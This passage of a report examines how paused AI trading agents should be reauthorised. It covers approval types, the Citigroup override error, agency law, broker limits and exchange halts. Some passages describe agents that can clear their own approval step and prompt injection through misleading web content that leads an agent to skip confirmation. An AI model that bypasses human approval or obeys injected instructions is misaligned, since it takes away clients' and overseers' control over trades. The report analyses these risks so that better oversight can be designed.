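Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built and tested a similar system. It allows an action only when

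(at least one permission applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (every check ran without error)

If data is missing, the system blocks the action. The rules can also refer to earlier events, so the system can block a repeat of an order whose outcome is unknown. The researchers proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules.

In simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions. With LeanGuard they carried out none, and their success rate fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attempts to hijack the agents from 57.9% to 5.9%. But that version mostly limited agents to reading information, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The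 test is therefore weak evidence of how well LeanGuard would protect an agent that is allowed to trade.

For the example client, a rule might require shares to make up 55% to 65% of the account after any trade. Lean can prove that the $30,000 sale complies, since ($330,000 − $30,000) ÷ $500,000 is 60%. If the price feed froze before share prices fell 20%, the same proof would succeed, even though the sale would leave 54% of the account in shares. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on accurate inputs.

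The proof is also useful only if the rule means what its author intended. AllPath's faulty cap on Nvidia, which compared a weight of 0.12 with a limit of 12, is a valid statement in Lean, so the kernel would have approved purchases far beyond the intended 12% of the account. Rashie's example of a rule bans trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. That limit could apply to each trade or to the day's total, and Lean would enforce either version equally strictly.

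A trade can follow a correct rule and still not suit the client. "Don't sell into a panic" could become a ban on selling shares on any day the market falls more than 3%. Lean could enforce that ban, but it could not be used to determine whether 3% is the right definition of a panic, or whether the client needs cash that day. If the client has lost a job and must pay for a house in three months, an order that restores the portfolio to 60/40 could be a bad trade even though it would pass every check.

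## What a human must do to reauthorise trading

A pause ends when somebody decides that the agent may trade again. "Human approval" can mean either that decision or tapping "OK" on a single order, and a client who has done one has not necessarily done the other.

### Four acts called approval

| Act | What the person vouches for | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one order | This trade suits the client at roughly the current price | One order |
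| Overriding a warning | The warning is mistaken or does not matter here | The order or batch that set off the warning |
| Resetting a tripped limit | The cause of the pause has gone or was harmless | Every order until the limit trips again |
| Renewing the agent's authority | The mandate, model, tools and limits still suit the client | Every order until the authority expires |

Suppose a 3% daily loss trigger pauses the example client's agent after it has sold $30,000 of shares but before it has bought the bonds. The client could approve the bond purchase alone, without deciding whether the agent may place its next order. If the broker warns that the purchase exceeds 5% of the account, a client who overrides the warning accepts 6% for this purchase. Resetting the loss limit is a broader approval because it lets the agent place orders that the client has never seen. To renew the agent's authority,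 the client must decide that this model, with these tools and limits, should keep running the account.

Resetting a limit and renewing authority both count as reauthorisation, because both let a paused agent trade again. Approving a single order does not count, and software should keep that approval separate from lifting the pause. If tapping "OK" on a bond purchase also lifted the pause, the client would restart the agent without looking at why it stopped.

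EU and UK rules already assign some of these acts to different people. A trader can override a soft block, but only a designated member of staff can restart a strategy that was switched off for repeating too many times. The FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), the UK version of part of RTS 6, requires senior management to designate the person who authorises a new trading algorithm or a substantial update. The firm must also record who made each material change and who approved it.

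These rules still apply to a firm whose traders approve every order. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if software sets the price, timing or size of an order and a trader only authorises it.

### Approving orders one at a time

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 survey of 26 options-trading systems recorded whether a person has to approve each order.

| Human step | Systems |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
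| An approval step that the agent can clear, that is off by default, or that a setting removes | 7 |
| A person must approve every order in every configuration | 3 |
| The model can only veto trades | 2 |
| The system gives advice and cannot place orders | 4 |

The first two rows together contain 17 systems that can trade without a mandatory human step, including six of the eight broker connections in the survey.

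Customers can waive some approval steps. Robinhood skips its approval step if the customer asks. Some customers do not yet have this step for outside agents because Robinhood is still introducing it, according to Finder's *Robinhood Agentic Accounts*. An open-source connector for Charles Schwab accounts does not require human approval if the user starts it with a particular command-line option.

In other systems, the agent can get past the step without the customer. At tastytrade, the agent requests and uses the code that releases an order. In tasty-agent, an unofficial tool for tastytrade accounts, the model is only instructed to ask for confirmation, and it can place an order with a single call to the order tool. A misleading article could lead the agent to ignore the instruction.

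The total of 17 combines cases where a customer can turn approvals off with cases where an agent can bypass a human decision by clearing its own check. In the first, the customer has at least chosen to go without approvals. The total also measures what the systems allow, so it does not show how many customers leave approvals on.

Requiring a person to approve each order does not cap the potential loss. The three systems with compulsory approval are the AI connections of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, and a small open-source agent for the crypto exchange Deribit. All three can still place trades with unlimited potential loss. Interactive Brokers' highest options level permits uncovered calls, and TradeStation's connector adds no restrictions to what the account may do.

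Suppose a client approves the sale of one call with a $100 strike and collects $100. If the share price rises to $200, the client loses $9,900. At $300 the loss is $19,900, and it keeps growing with the price. The approval limited the agent to one order, but only a maximum-loss limit enforced by the broker would have capped the loss.

The person approving also sees only the finished order, which, as Wang and Saxena point out, does not show a hidden instruction in a web page or a false figure from a data tool. A client can't check a statement about implied volatility by looking at a price chart. Someone who approves orders one at a time can also miss a pattern. The client whose agent moved $2,000 a week into crypto might have approved all 25 purchases, since each looked small.

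These are mainly design weaknesses. The researchers found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

### Overridden warnings at Citigroup

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader mistakenly entered 58 million units instead of $58 million, then overrode hundreds of warnings with one click.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the mistake looked right on screen. It was a UK bank holiday, and the tool the trader might have used to build the order was unavailable. The trader entered the order directly and checked its value in one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and continued, although other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

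At 08:56 the pop-up with 711 warnings appeared. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. One soft block was supposed to warn about orders worth more than $100 million in total. Without price data it could not calculate the total, so it displayed a message about missing data at the bottom of the list. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override.

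A second box then appeared for final confirmation. It showed the correct value of the orders that the hard blocks had not stopped, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", although this was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Displaying the right number was therefore not enough. ESMA recommends requiring active input to override a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. If Citigroup's software had required the trader to retype the total value, the trader would probably have typed 58 million. The software could then have compared this with $196 billion and rejected the order.

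Habit may also have played a part. In November 2020 another order from the same desk went wrong after a trader closed the same kind of pop-up warning. The trader indicated that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's internal auditors had found three months earlier that nobody monitored whether its European traders' overrides were appropriate. The firm therefore had little chance of noticing if traders had stopped reading the warnings.

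The people who should have caught the error also missed it. The desk that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that mainly watched clients' orders. The covering desk did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything.

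Automatic controls did better, with four of them suspending 242 of the 284 orders that reached the trading algorithm. The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a growing short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of about $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10. The FCA puts Citigroup's loss at $48 million. The two regulators' fines totalled £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

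### Changing limits and monitoring the agent

The quickest way to get a blocked order through is to raise the limit that blocked it. ESMA says traders should not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit first. Any change to the limit should involve the risk management and compliance functions. Resetting a tripped limit is a smaller decision than changing it, since the same limit still applies afterwards.

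Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a size limit in one pricing system about 985 times without the required approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that 31 of the changes increased the limit, and that the traders did not know they needed approval.

In March 2020, a Citigroup desk also raised the threshold for suspending trading in a share after a large price move, from 5% to 15%, because of the turbulence at the start of the Covid pandemic. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error of May 2022, when it let through orders that the old one would have stopped. A temporary increase should therefore expire on a set date unless somebody renews it.

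The FCA reports that after the error, Citigroup restored the 5% threshold and added the missing hard block on total value, set at $4 billion for a basket of shares. That block would not stop a $3 billion order entered in place of a $58 million one, so the firm still depends on its smaller limits for individual shares.

Someone also has to watch the agent once it restarts. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time. Under the European Commission's text, alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. ESMA adds that the independent staff must not report to the trader or take part in the trading, and must have enough authority to challenge the trader. The head of the trading desk does not qualify, and neither does the IT department, which lacks that authority. Independence is also not enough if the risk team's software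 hides most of the alerts, as it did at Citigroup.

A client with an agent at a retail broker has no independent risk function, so the person who controls the limits may also want to win back money after a loss. As a partial substitute, the broker could apply a tighter limit immediately but wait until the next day to apply a looser one.

### Conditions for a meaningful restart

A client who presses "Resume" vouches for things they may have had no chance to check. A meaningful reauthorisation must meet at least five conditions, which draw on the EU rules, AllPath's design and Wang and Saxena's recommendations.

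**The person knows the cause.** The client should see which trigger fired, what set it off and what has changed since. If the market fell and the agent did nothing unusual, there may be nothing to repair. If the agent used old prices, someone needs to confirm that the price feed works again. At Knight Capital, technicians tried a fix before they had found the fault and made the problem worse. When nobody can identify the cause, it is safer to leave the agent demoted.

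**The agent's records must match the broker's before trading resumes.** Suppose the agent is selling $30,000 of shares in ten equal slices, and new orders are stopped after six have sold. The seventh is already resting in the market and fills during the pause. If the agent restarts from its old records, it will sell four more slices, for a total of $33,000. The European Commission's rules require firms to reconcile their trading logs with information from brokers and venues, in real time where that information is available in real time. A client restarting an agent likewise needs to compare its records of holdings, cash, resting orders and the expiry dates of any hedges with the broker's.

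The person reauthorising trading also needs to check the rules inside the agent. When AllPath's operator reactivates a strategy, the system prompts for a second confirmation and displays a warning about single-use rules that have already fired. Without this warning, a client could restart an agent whose stop-loss is still switched off.

**The screen displays current prices and the worst-case loss.** Zhang gives a sample approval card for an order to buy $2,000 of AMD shares when the price drops below $155. The rule triggered at $154.62, but by the time the card appears the price is $164.15, or 6.2% higher. The order was meant to buy after a fall, and a card with only the original price would not show that the price has since recovered.

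Delays also affected orders during AllPath's trial. According to the agent's notes, approval took roughly 20 to 120 minutes. One sale of Micron shares was meant for a price above $1,050 but filled at $1,038, and a purchase meant for below $1,030 filled at $1,034.

AllPath's card does not include a worst-case loss. Before restarting the agent, the client needs that figure for the whole account, because the agent will place many orders. In the earlier stress scenario, an unexpected move into crypto raised the possible loss from $70,000 to $115,000. A client who saw the higher figure before the restart would have a reason to ask what happened.

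**The approval goes through a channel the agent cannot use.** An agent with access to the client's email or browser could click an approval link itself. Wang and Saxena recommend a separate channel and a confirmation tied to a digest of the order, which is a short code calculated from the order's details. Changing the price or size changes the code and invalidates the approval. For a restart, the digest should cover the mandate, the limits and the model version, because otherwise a client could approve one version of the agent and start another.

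AllPath's chat agent cannot approve anything, including its own proposals. The system sends approval links that work only once, even if the order then fails. It stores the links in scrambled form so that someone who stole the database could not use them.

**The approval expires.** AllPath's links stop working after 24 hours. That may suit a change to a long-term strategy, but Bitcoin typically moves about 3.5% a day, so an order could be out of date much sooner. An order approval could lapse after an hour or once the price moves by more than 1%, whichever comes first. General authority can last longer. EU and UK firms must validate their algorithms every year, so a year is a reasonable upper limit for an agent whose model, tools and mandate have not changed.

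### Full or staged restart

A full restart gives the agent back all its powers at once. In a staged restart, the agent begins with lower limits and regains its powers in steps. The closest legal parallel to a staged restart is a rule for new algorithms. According to the FCA, before deploying a new algorithm, a firm must limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues it uses. A firm could set the same limits again after a serious fault.

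For the example client, a staged restart might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose orders for the client to approve | The client understands and accepts every proposal for two weeks |
| 2 | Trade alone, up to 2% of the account per order and 4% a day | A month passes with no unexplained orders |
| 3 | Trade under its old limits | It stays here until the next pause or the authority expires |

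Under the earlier daily turnover limit of 15%, the agent could trade $75,000 a day. At stage 2 it could trade $20,000. If an undetected fault made each trade lose 10% of its value, the loss on the first day would be $2,000 instead of $7,500. However, the client's $60,000 rebalance would take three days instead of one.

A short run of good orders is weak evidence that a fault is gone. An agent that gets one order in ten wrong at random still has a 35% chance of getting its next ten orders right, and about a 4% chance of getting the next 30 right. A fast-trading agent could place 30 orders in a morning, but the example client's agent might need years. Replaying past situations gives more evidence in less time, if the tests resemble the fault that caused the pause. Small orders also won't reveal a fault that appears only in large ones.

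Lower limits can be dangerous when the account needs a complete hedge. In the earlier hedging example, the client needs 30 puts to protect all the shares. If a staged restart allows only 15 and the share price falls to $80, the client loses $37,500 plus the cost of 15 puts. With a full hedge, the client would lose $15,000 plus the cost of 30. A person should restore such a hedge by hand before the agent restarts, or exempt it from the lower limits.

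A full restart makes sense when the cause of the pause was outside the agent and the client can confirm that it is gone. For example, a drawdown trigger may have counted a withdrawal as a loss. After a model change or an unexplained fault, a staged restart is the better default.

### What AllPath's operator approved and removed

AllPath offers a rare record of the same agent working with and without approval of its nightly changes to its trading strategies.

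From 11 to 27 August 2026, every proposed change needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the six proposals and vetoed two. Both vetoed proposals passed every automatic check. They would have bought shares near the market price, after a rally had left the agent's planned purchase prices far below it. The operator rejected them, believing that chip stocks move in cycles and that the price would come back down. Code could not have made that objection, but this does not mean the operator was right about the market.

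The median wait for a decision was 8.8 hours. The shortest was 11 minutes and the longest, which included a weekend, was 80.7 hours. Such waits may be tolerable for a change to a long-term strategy but would be far too long for replacing a hedge that expires the next day.

From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, the nightly changes took effect without approval. The agent made 56 changes, each within about two minutes of proposing it, and the automatic checks rejected none. Thirty-two applied to the paper account and 24 to a second account that mirrored the operator's real holdings but could not place orders.

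The operator still reviewed the agent's work, but later. The 56 changes added 19 rules, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. On 31 August, for example, the agent added the same option-selling rule to four strategies, and the operator deleted all four copies on 8 September. Zhang notes that a removal does not prove the rule was wrong. But the rules could have traded before they were removed, and reviewing them later cannot undo completed trades.

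These results cannot establish which arrangement is safer. The only operator was the study's lead author, the agent traded only simulated money, and market conditions changed between the two periods. The drawdown breaker never tripped, so the trial never tested a restart after a serious loss. A person who has just lost real money might examine the agent more carefully, or might restart it too soon to try to recover the loss.

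### How well people review an agent's proposals

Across both periods, AllPath's operator approved 68 of 72 strategy changes and orders (94%). The proposals may have been good, and a high approval rate is unsurprising because most of them came out of the operator's own chats with the agent. The rate could also reflect automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many of the 68 a careful reviewer should have rejected.

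The quality of review matters as much as the quality of the trigger. Suppose a trigger catches 95% of faults, but the client recognises only 70% of the caught faults as real and restarts the agent after the other 30%. Together they permanently stop about 67% of faults. Improving the trigger to 99% would raise that to only 69%, while improving the client's recognition rate to 90% instead would raise it to 86%.

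Frequent false alarms probably make recognition worse. If only about one pause in 22 is for a real fault, as in the earlier example, pressing "Resume" can become a habit, as closing a familiar pop-up may have been for the Citigroup trader in November 2020.

A firm can test its reviewers by planting faulty proposals among the real ones. It might send 20 test orders over a few months, some with an extra zero and others with a missing hedge, and block them from reaching the market whatever the reviewer decides. If the reviewer approves six, the firm cannot rely on approval alone to catch the kinds of mistake the reviewer missed. It could also record how long each decision takes, because a reviewer who clears a long list of warnings in two seconds has not read it.

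## Who has authority to restart the agent

Only someone with authority over the account can decide to put the example client's $500,000 back into the market, and sometimes several people have to agree. An engineer at the company that supplies the AI model can't make that decision, even though the engineer may understand a fault better than anyone else.

### Authority under agency law

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes the standard summary of the US rules, which courts often follow but aren't bound by. Under its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. An adviser who manages a client's portfolio is an agent in this sense.

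Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. A 60/40 mandate gives the example client's adviser actual authority to sell $30,000 of shares to restore the split, but not to put $50,000 into crypto.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a client signs a broker's form that lets an adviser trade, then privately tells the adviser to sell nothing before Monday. If the adviser sells on Friday, the broker has no reason to doubt the order, so the sale probably binds the client. The client may still have a claim against the adviser for ignoring the instruction.

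A principal can normally revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, even after promising not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, but apparent authority lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. A client who wants an adviser to stop trading should therefore tell both the adviser and the broker.

Authority can also end without being revoked, if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. For example, an adviser who learns that a client has lost a job and needs cash for a house in three months should check with the client before restarting a 60/40 strategy. Trading software may never receive this information, so a person has to ask the client about such changes.

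Some powers, such as a lender's right to sell collateral, survive revocation because they protect the person who holds them. A client who has borrowed from a broker to invest can stop the AI agent but normally cannot stop the broker from selling shares to recover the loan.

An agent may appoint a subagent only with the principal's actual or apparent permission, and remains responsible for what the subagent does. An adviser who wants another firm to decide when trading restarts therefore needs the client's permission, preferably in the mandate.

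### Whose authority the software's orders carry

Only a person or an organisation can be an agent in law, and US agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by a US law firm, predicts that courts will ask whether the human or company that deployed the AI authorised what it did. In a self-directed account, the AI agent's orders carry the client's authority, while under a discretionary mandate they carry the authority the client gave the adviser.

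An AI agent has no authority of its own to restart itself or another AI agent. If a program restarts an agent automatically, the authority has to come from a person who agreed to the arrangement beforehand.

Legal scholars disagree about how much agency law can help govern AI agents. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to identify problems such as discretion and loyalty, but warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that makes fast decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, and argue that the interfaces connecting an AI agent to outside services can restrain it more effectively than the law restrains a person.

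An adviser who trades after receiving notice that the client has withdrawn authority risks a lawsuit. A language model faces no such risk, and it might misread "stop" in a chat or have another task already scheduled. The client can revoke its access more reliably by disconnecting it at the broker than by sending it a message.

### Written discretion and the adviser's duty

Before a US broker can make investment decisions for a customer, FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* requires the customer to authorise "a stated individual or individuals" in writing and the firm to accept the account in writing. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice* describes an earlier draft that would have required the customer to name a natural person. A language model fits neither description, so a broker that uses one for a discretionary account still needs a named person with authority to trade. That person is the natural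 choice to restart the agent after an ordinary pause. If they leave the firm, a colleague the client has not authorised should not take over the decision.

The firm must also approve each discretionary order promptly in writing, review the account often, and prevent trading that is excessive for the customer's finances. Approval can come after the order is placed, so it may not stop a mistake. It also creates a lot of work for a firm whose agent trades often, since an agent that places one order a minute would need 390 approvals a day.

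The rule makes an exception when a customer orders a definite amount of a specified security and leaves only the time and price to the broker. This permission normally lapses at the end of the business day. Suppose the example client tells the broker to sell 300 shares of a fund and lets the broker choose when. If a pause lasts overnight, the broker needs a new instruction in the morning, unless the client signed and dated a longer permission.

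Rule 3260 applies to brokers. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. The Restatement likewise requires agents in general to act loyally in everything connected with the relationship, and bars them from using their position to take a material benefit from a third party. The client can consent to a conflict of interest, but only if the agent discloses every material fact and the consent covers a specific act or a specified type of act. A clause that lets the adviser restart the AI agent "at any time" would therefore probably not excuse a restart meant to earn commissions.

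A portfolio manager does not usually need the client's signature for each restart within the mandate. The client does need to agree if the restart adds a new asset class or raises a loss limit set in the mandate.

### Self-directed accounts

When clients connect their own agents, the broker's terms can leave the decision to restart an agent entirely to them. Robinhood's terms require the client to monitor positions and make sure the agent is working as intended. The client also assumes "all risk" for the agent's trades, and Robinhood disclaims responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. The client therefore has to decide whether an agent that has hit the client's own loss limit should trade again.

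Such terms may not settle every dispute. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out that brokers might seem to endorse an AI tool by supporting it, and asks whether they could face legal or reputational harm if it fails. UK brokers must also consider the Consumer Duty, which requires them to aim for good outcomes for retail customers.

Carolan also describes a "know your agent" framework from a paper on AI payments co-written by the FCA's head of innovation. The framework covers whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how the parties have documented its authority, what records of its actions exist, and who is liable. A broker could check these points again before reconnecting an agent, because they may have changed since the customer first connected it.

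### The broker's own limits

A client who accepts all the risk still cannot lift the broker's limits. SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. These checks protect the broker and the rest of the market as well as the customer. The broker must keep them under its "direct and exclusive control" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

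As a narrow exception, a broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to perform them. It can never hand over the financial limits, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of SEC staff and is not binding.

Suppose the example client limits the agent to $75,000 of trades a day, and the broker sets its own limit of $200,000. When the agent reaches $75,000, the client can raise that limit, but only the broker can allow trades beyond $200,000. The client might promise to cover any loss, but that promise is worth little to the broker if the client runs out of money.

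SEC staff allow a broker to raise a limit that has blocked an order, if the circumstances justify it. The broker must follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of problems that examiners have found, adds that brokers should restore the old limit after a temporary change. It also criticises brokers that let an outside trading system set their financial limits without their involvement.

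Sometimes even the client's own broker cannot lift the limit, because it sends its orders through a second broker that has access to the exchange. The rule applies to the second broker, and the SEC's staff treat the first broker as the second broker's customer. If the first broker's combined orders reach the second broker's credit limit, the example client's order could fail even though the client has done nothing unusual.

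The rule covers securities on exchanges and similar trading systems, including those that trade securities futures. It does not cover other futures, which Webull's agents can trade, so the authority to lift limits on those futures comes from other rules and from the broker's contract.

### ESMA on clients' and vendors' algorithms

The EU has a similar rule for direct electronic access, where a client sends orders to a trading venue using a member firm's trading code. ESMA expects the member firm to check every such order with controls that are separate from the client's and that only the member firm may change. An investment fund that restarts its agent after a fault can therefore reset its own limits but not the member firm's.

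When the client is an EU investment firm, both the client and the firm that provides the access must comply with the rules on algorithmic trading. If the client is not an investment firm subject to those rules, the access provider alone is responsible for ensuring that the client's trading complies. It therefore has good reason to ask what went wrong before restoring the agent's access.

An investment firm remains fully responsible when it buys an algorithm or pays someone else to run one. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend or end trading without the vendor's consent. ESMA does not discuss who should restart trading, but the vendor should not make the final decision, because the firm is responsible for the orders that follow. The vendor should explain the fault and show that it has fixed it.

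ESMA wants a designated function inside the firm to help set the pre-trade controls, even when the firm outsources its risk management. It would make sense for that function to also approve restarts after a serious fault.

### Brokers that refuse outside agents

Some firms block outside agents from client accounts, even when the client has given permission. Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that Charles Schwab blocks AI agents that try to log in as clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said in October that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week.

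Schwab allows clients to trade through language models, using a connection that it controls. Wurster says that some clients trade this way and that the practice is growing. The models cannot move money. Schwab has also connected to a version of Claude for financial advisers, but limits it to reading information.

JPMorgan Chase has taken a similar position. In *'You don't want rogue agents'*, Hong (2026) quotes its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying that letting in just any outside agent is "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson said the bank blocks agents that try to access accounts using customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. According to Cohen, the Financial Times reported similar limits at Citigroup and Bank of America. The German bank Scalable Capital is more open. Hong reports that its customers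 can place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but must approve the trades, and that the assistants cannot withdraw money.

These firms may have commercial as well as safety reasons for refusing shared passwords. Schwab is promoting its own AI assistant, and its shares fell more than 6% in one session after Meta announced Muse, an agent that can give customers financial guidance. But there is a practical case for the refusal. If an agent logs in as the client, the broker may be unable to tell them apart and may have to lock the client out to pause the agent. With a separate connection, the broker can cut off the agent while the client closes positions by hand.

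Meta is working on a standard called Poppy, which would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. This could help a broker recognise an agent, but the broker would still have to decide whether to admit it.

### Matching the cause to the approver

Who should approve a restart depends on what caused the pause. The approvers suggested below are based on who controls each limit and who can judge the problem.

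| Cause of the pause | Who should clear it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A market fall trips the account's loss limit | The client if self-directed; otherwise the portfolio manager, unless the mandate reserves the decision for the client | The limit protects the client, and nothing needs repair |
| The client's needs have changed | The client | Only the client can change the mandate |
| The agent breaks the mandate or makes trades nobody can explain | An independent risk officer, after hearing from the portfolio manager | The manager may be defending a poor decision |
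| An order exceeds the broker's limit | The broker | The broker has exclusive control of it |
| A model, data feed or connection fails | The client or firm running the agent, after the technology provider confirms the repair | The provider understands the fault but has no authority over the account |
| Someone else may be using the client's login | The broker, then the client | The broker must confirm who is giving the instruction |

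A self-directed client has no independent risk officer, so the client has to clear a mandate breach alone. The broker could compensate by keeping the agent demoted until the client has reviewed the unexplained trades.

Restarting an agent after a single mistake can require several approvals. Suppose a model fault turns a $30,000 sale into a $300,000 order, which exceeds both the client's limit and the broker's. The provider should confirm that the fault is fixed, the client should decide whether to trust the agent again, and the broker should decide whether to accept its orders. If any of them objects, the agent should stay paused.

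Each extra approval adds delay. If three people each have an independent 80% chance of answering within a day, there is only a 51% chance that all three will. Firms should therefore ask only the people whose limits or responsibilities the pause involves.

### Four difficult cases

Suppose a client's account falls from $500,000 to $450,000, and a 10% drawdown limit pauses the agent. The account needs an 11% gain to recover, and the client wants to restart the agent immediately with a looser limit. In a self-directed account, the client has the authority to do this. The broker could make the client wait before loosening the limit, but the client could still trade by hand or move the money elsewhere.

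Under a mandate, the adviser must follow the client's lawful instructions but also owes the client a duty of loyalty. The adviser should explain the risk, and can resign rather than carry out a strategy that seems reckless. If an unexplained fault caused part of the loss, the risk officer should keep the agent switched off even if the client wants it restarted, because the client can accept more investment risk but cannot confirm that the firm's software works. A person at the firm could place the client's trades in the meantime.

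Suppose an adviser earns 0.1% of the value of every trade, and the agent trades 12% of a client's $500,000 account each day. The adviser earns $60 a day from that client, so a five-day pause costs the adviser $300, or $300,000 if it affects 1,000 similar clients. An adviser who charges a percentage of the client's assets would lose nothing immediately.

The portfolio manager in this example should not lift the pause alone, even after disclosing the conflict. A risk officer whose pay does not depend on trading volume should make the decision. Carolan identifies the same conflict at brokers that charge per trade, since an agent that can trade around the clock may trade far more than a customer who has a job. Brokers that receive payments from market makers for customers' orders have a similar incentive.

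Joint account holders can be coprincipals of the same agent and disagree about whether to restart it. Their account agreement normally determines whether one of them can give instructions alone, but it may not mention AI agents. A cautious rule would let either holder pause the agent but require both to restart it, so that neither could undo the other's pause alone.

If both holders of a joint account must approve a restart, either can block it, so the client agreement also needs a way to resolve a deadlock. It could end the AI agent's authority if the holders have not agreed within 30 days, and leave both to approve trades by hand. The problem does not arise in Robinhood's agentic accounts, which only one person can hold.

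An adviser's authority continues when a client cannot be reached because they are on holiday, so the portfolio manager can restart the agent within the mandate after an ordinary pause. Under the Restatement, an individual client's death ends the adviser's authority once the adviser has notice of it. The client's loss of mental capacity ends the authority once the adviser has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has recognised it. A written document can keep the authority in force after the client loses capacity.

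A self-directed client may have nobody else with authority to restart the agent. Knowing the password does not give a relative authority to trade, and the broker should not make the decision for the client. The client can avoid the problem by giving someone written authority in advance, in a form that the broker accepts.

### When nobody answers

If nobody with authority responds, the agent can stay paused, someone can reduce the account's risk under standing instructions, or the agent can restart after a delay. The table compares these defaults for three separate problems. In each case, the pause begins on a Thursday and the client is away for ten trading days.

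| Default | Pause interrupts a rebalance, and bonds then rise 3% | Hedge expires on Friday, and the share fund then falls to $80 | A fault costs the account 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay paused | Client misses $900 | Client loses $60,000 | No further loss from the fault |
| Follow standing instructions | Client misses $900, unless the instructions cover the bond purchase | Client loses $15,000 plus the cost of new puts | No further loss, if the faulty agent is not the one following the instructions |
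| Restart after one trading day | Client misses little or nothing | Client loses $15,000 plus the cost of new puts, if the agent renews the hedge on Friday | Client loses about $43,000 |

If most pauses are false alarms, an automatic restart is usually harmless. In the earlier example, staying paused through the false alarms cost the client $18,900 for every real fault. If a real fault costs $43,000 after an automatic restart, staying paused is cheaper. Restarting automatically is cheaper if the fault would cost less than $18,900, or if long pauses cost the client more than the fault would.

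FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts lets a broker treat a customer's failure to reply as permission only when the broker moves customers in bulk from one money market fund to another, for example after a merger. The broker must first send a letter comparing the funds' fees and objectives, then wait at least 30 days. The rule doesn't cover paused software, and a client who agrees in advance to an automatic restart has done more than fail to reply. But the client should have to choose that setting explicitly.

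For most accounts, the safest default is to keep the agent paused and give a person, or separate software at the broker, a short list of permitted actions. For the hedge in the table, the client might write, "If I don't answer within four hours and my puts expire within two days, buy 30 new ones with a $95 strike for no more than $3,000. Don't sell any shares." If the 30 new puts cost more than $3,000, the person or software may not buy them, so the client should also say whether to buy fewer puts or choose a lower strike.

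An automatic restart is easier to justify after a brief outage, once the broker has confirmed that the connection works and that its own records match the agent's. The client could allow automatic restarts in advance for brief outages only, with a low daily trading limit until someone replies.

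## Exchange halts, and markets where nobody can stop all trading

An exchange halt stops and restarts trading for everyone at the same time, in one security or a whole market, whereas a client who pauses an agent stops only that agent. Share markets have had such halts for decades. Currencies, most bonds and crypto have no equivalent, so a client whose agent trades them has to write a substitute into the mandate.

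### US halts and price bands

Two systems cover US shares. Market-wide circuit breakers respond to a fall in the S&P 500 index from its previous close, and NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives their current settings. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) covers individual shares under the rules in the LULD Plan.

| Halt | What trips it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, Level 1 | S&P 500 down 7%, between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
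| Market-wide, Level 2 | S&P 500 down 13%, in the same hours | At least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, Level 3 | S&P 500 down 20%, at any time in the trading day | Rest of the day |
| Single share (LULD) | Price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Five minutes, which the exchange can extend by five |

Levels 1 and 2 can each trip only once a day. If the index falls 7% and keeps falling after trading resumes, the next halt comes at 13%.

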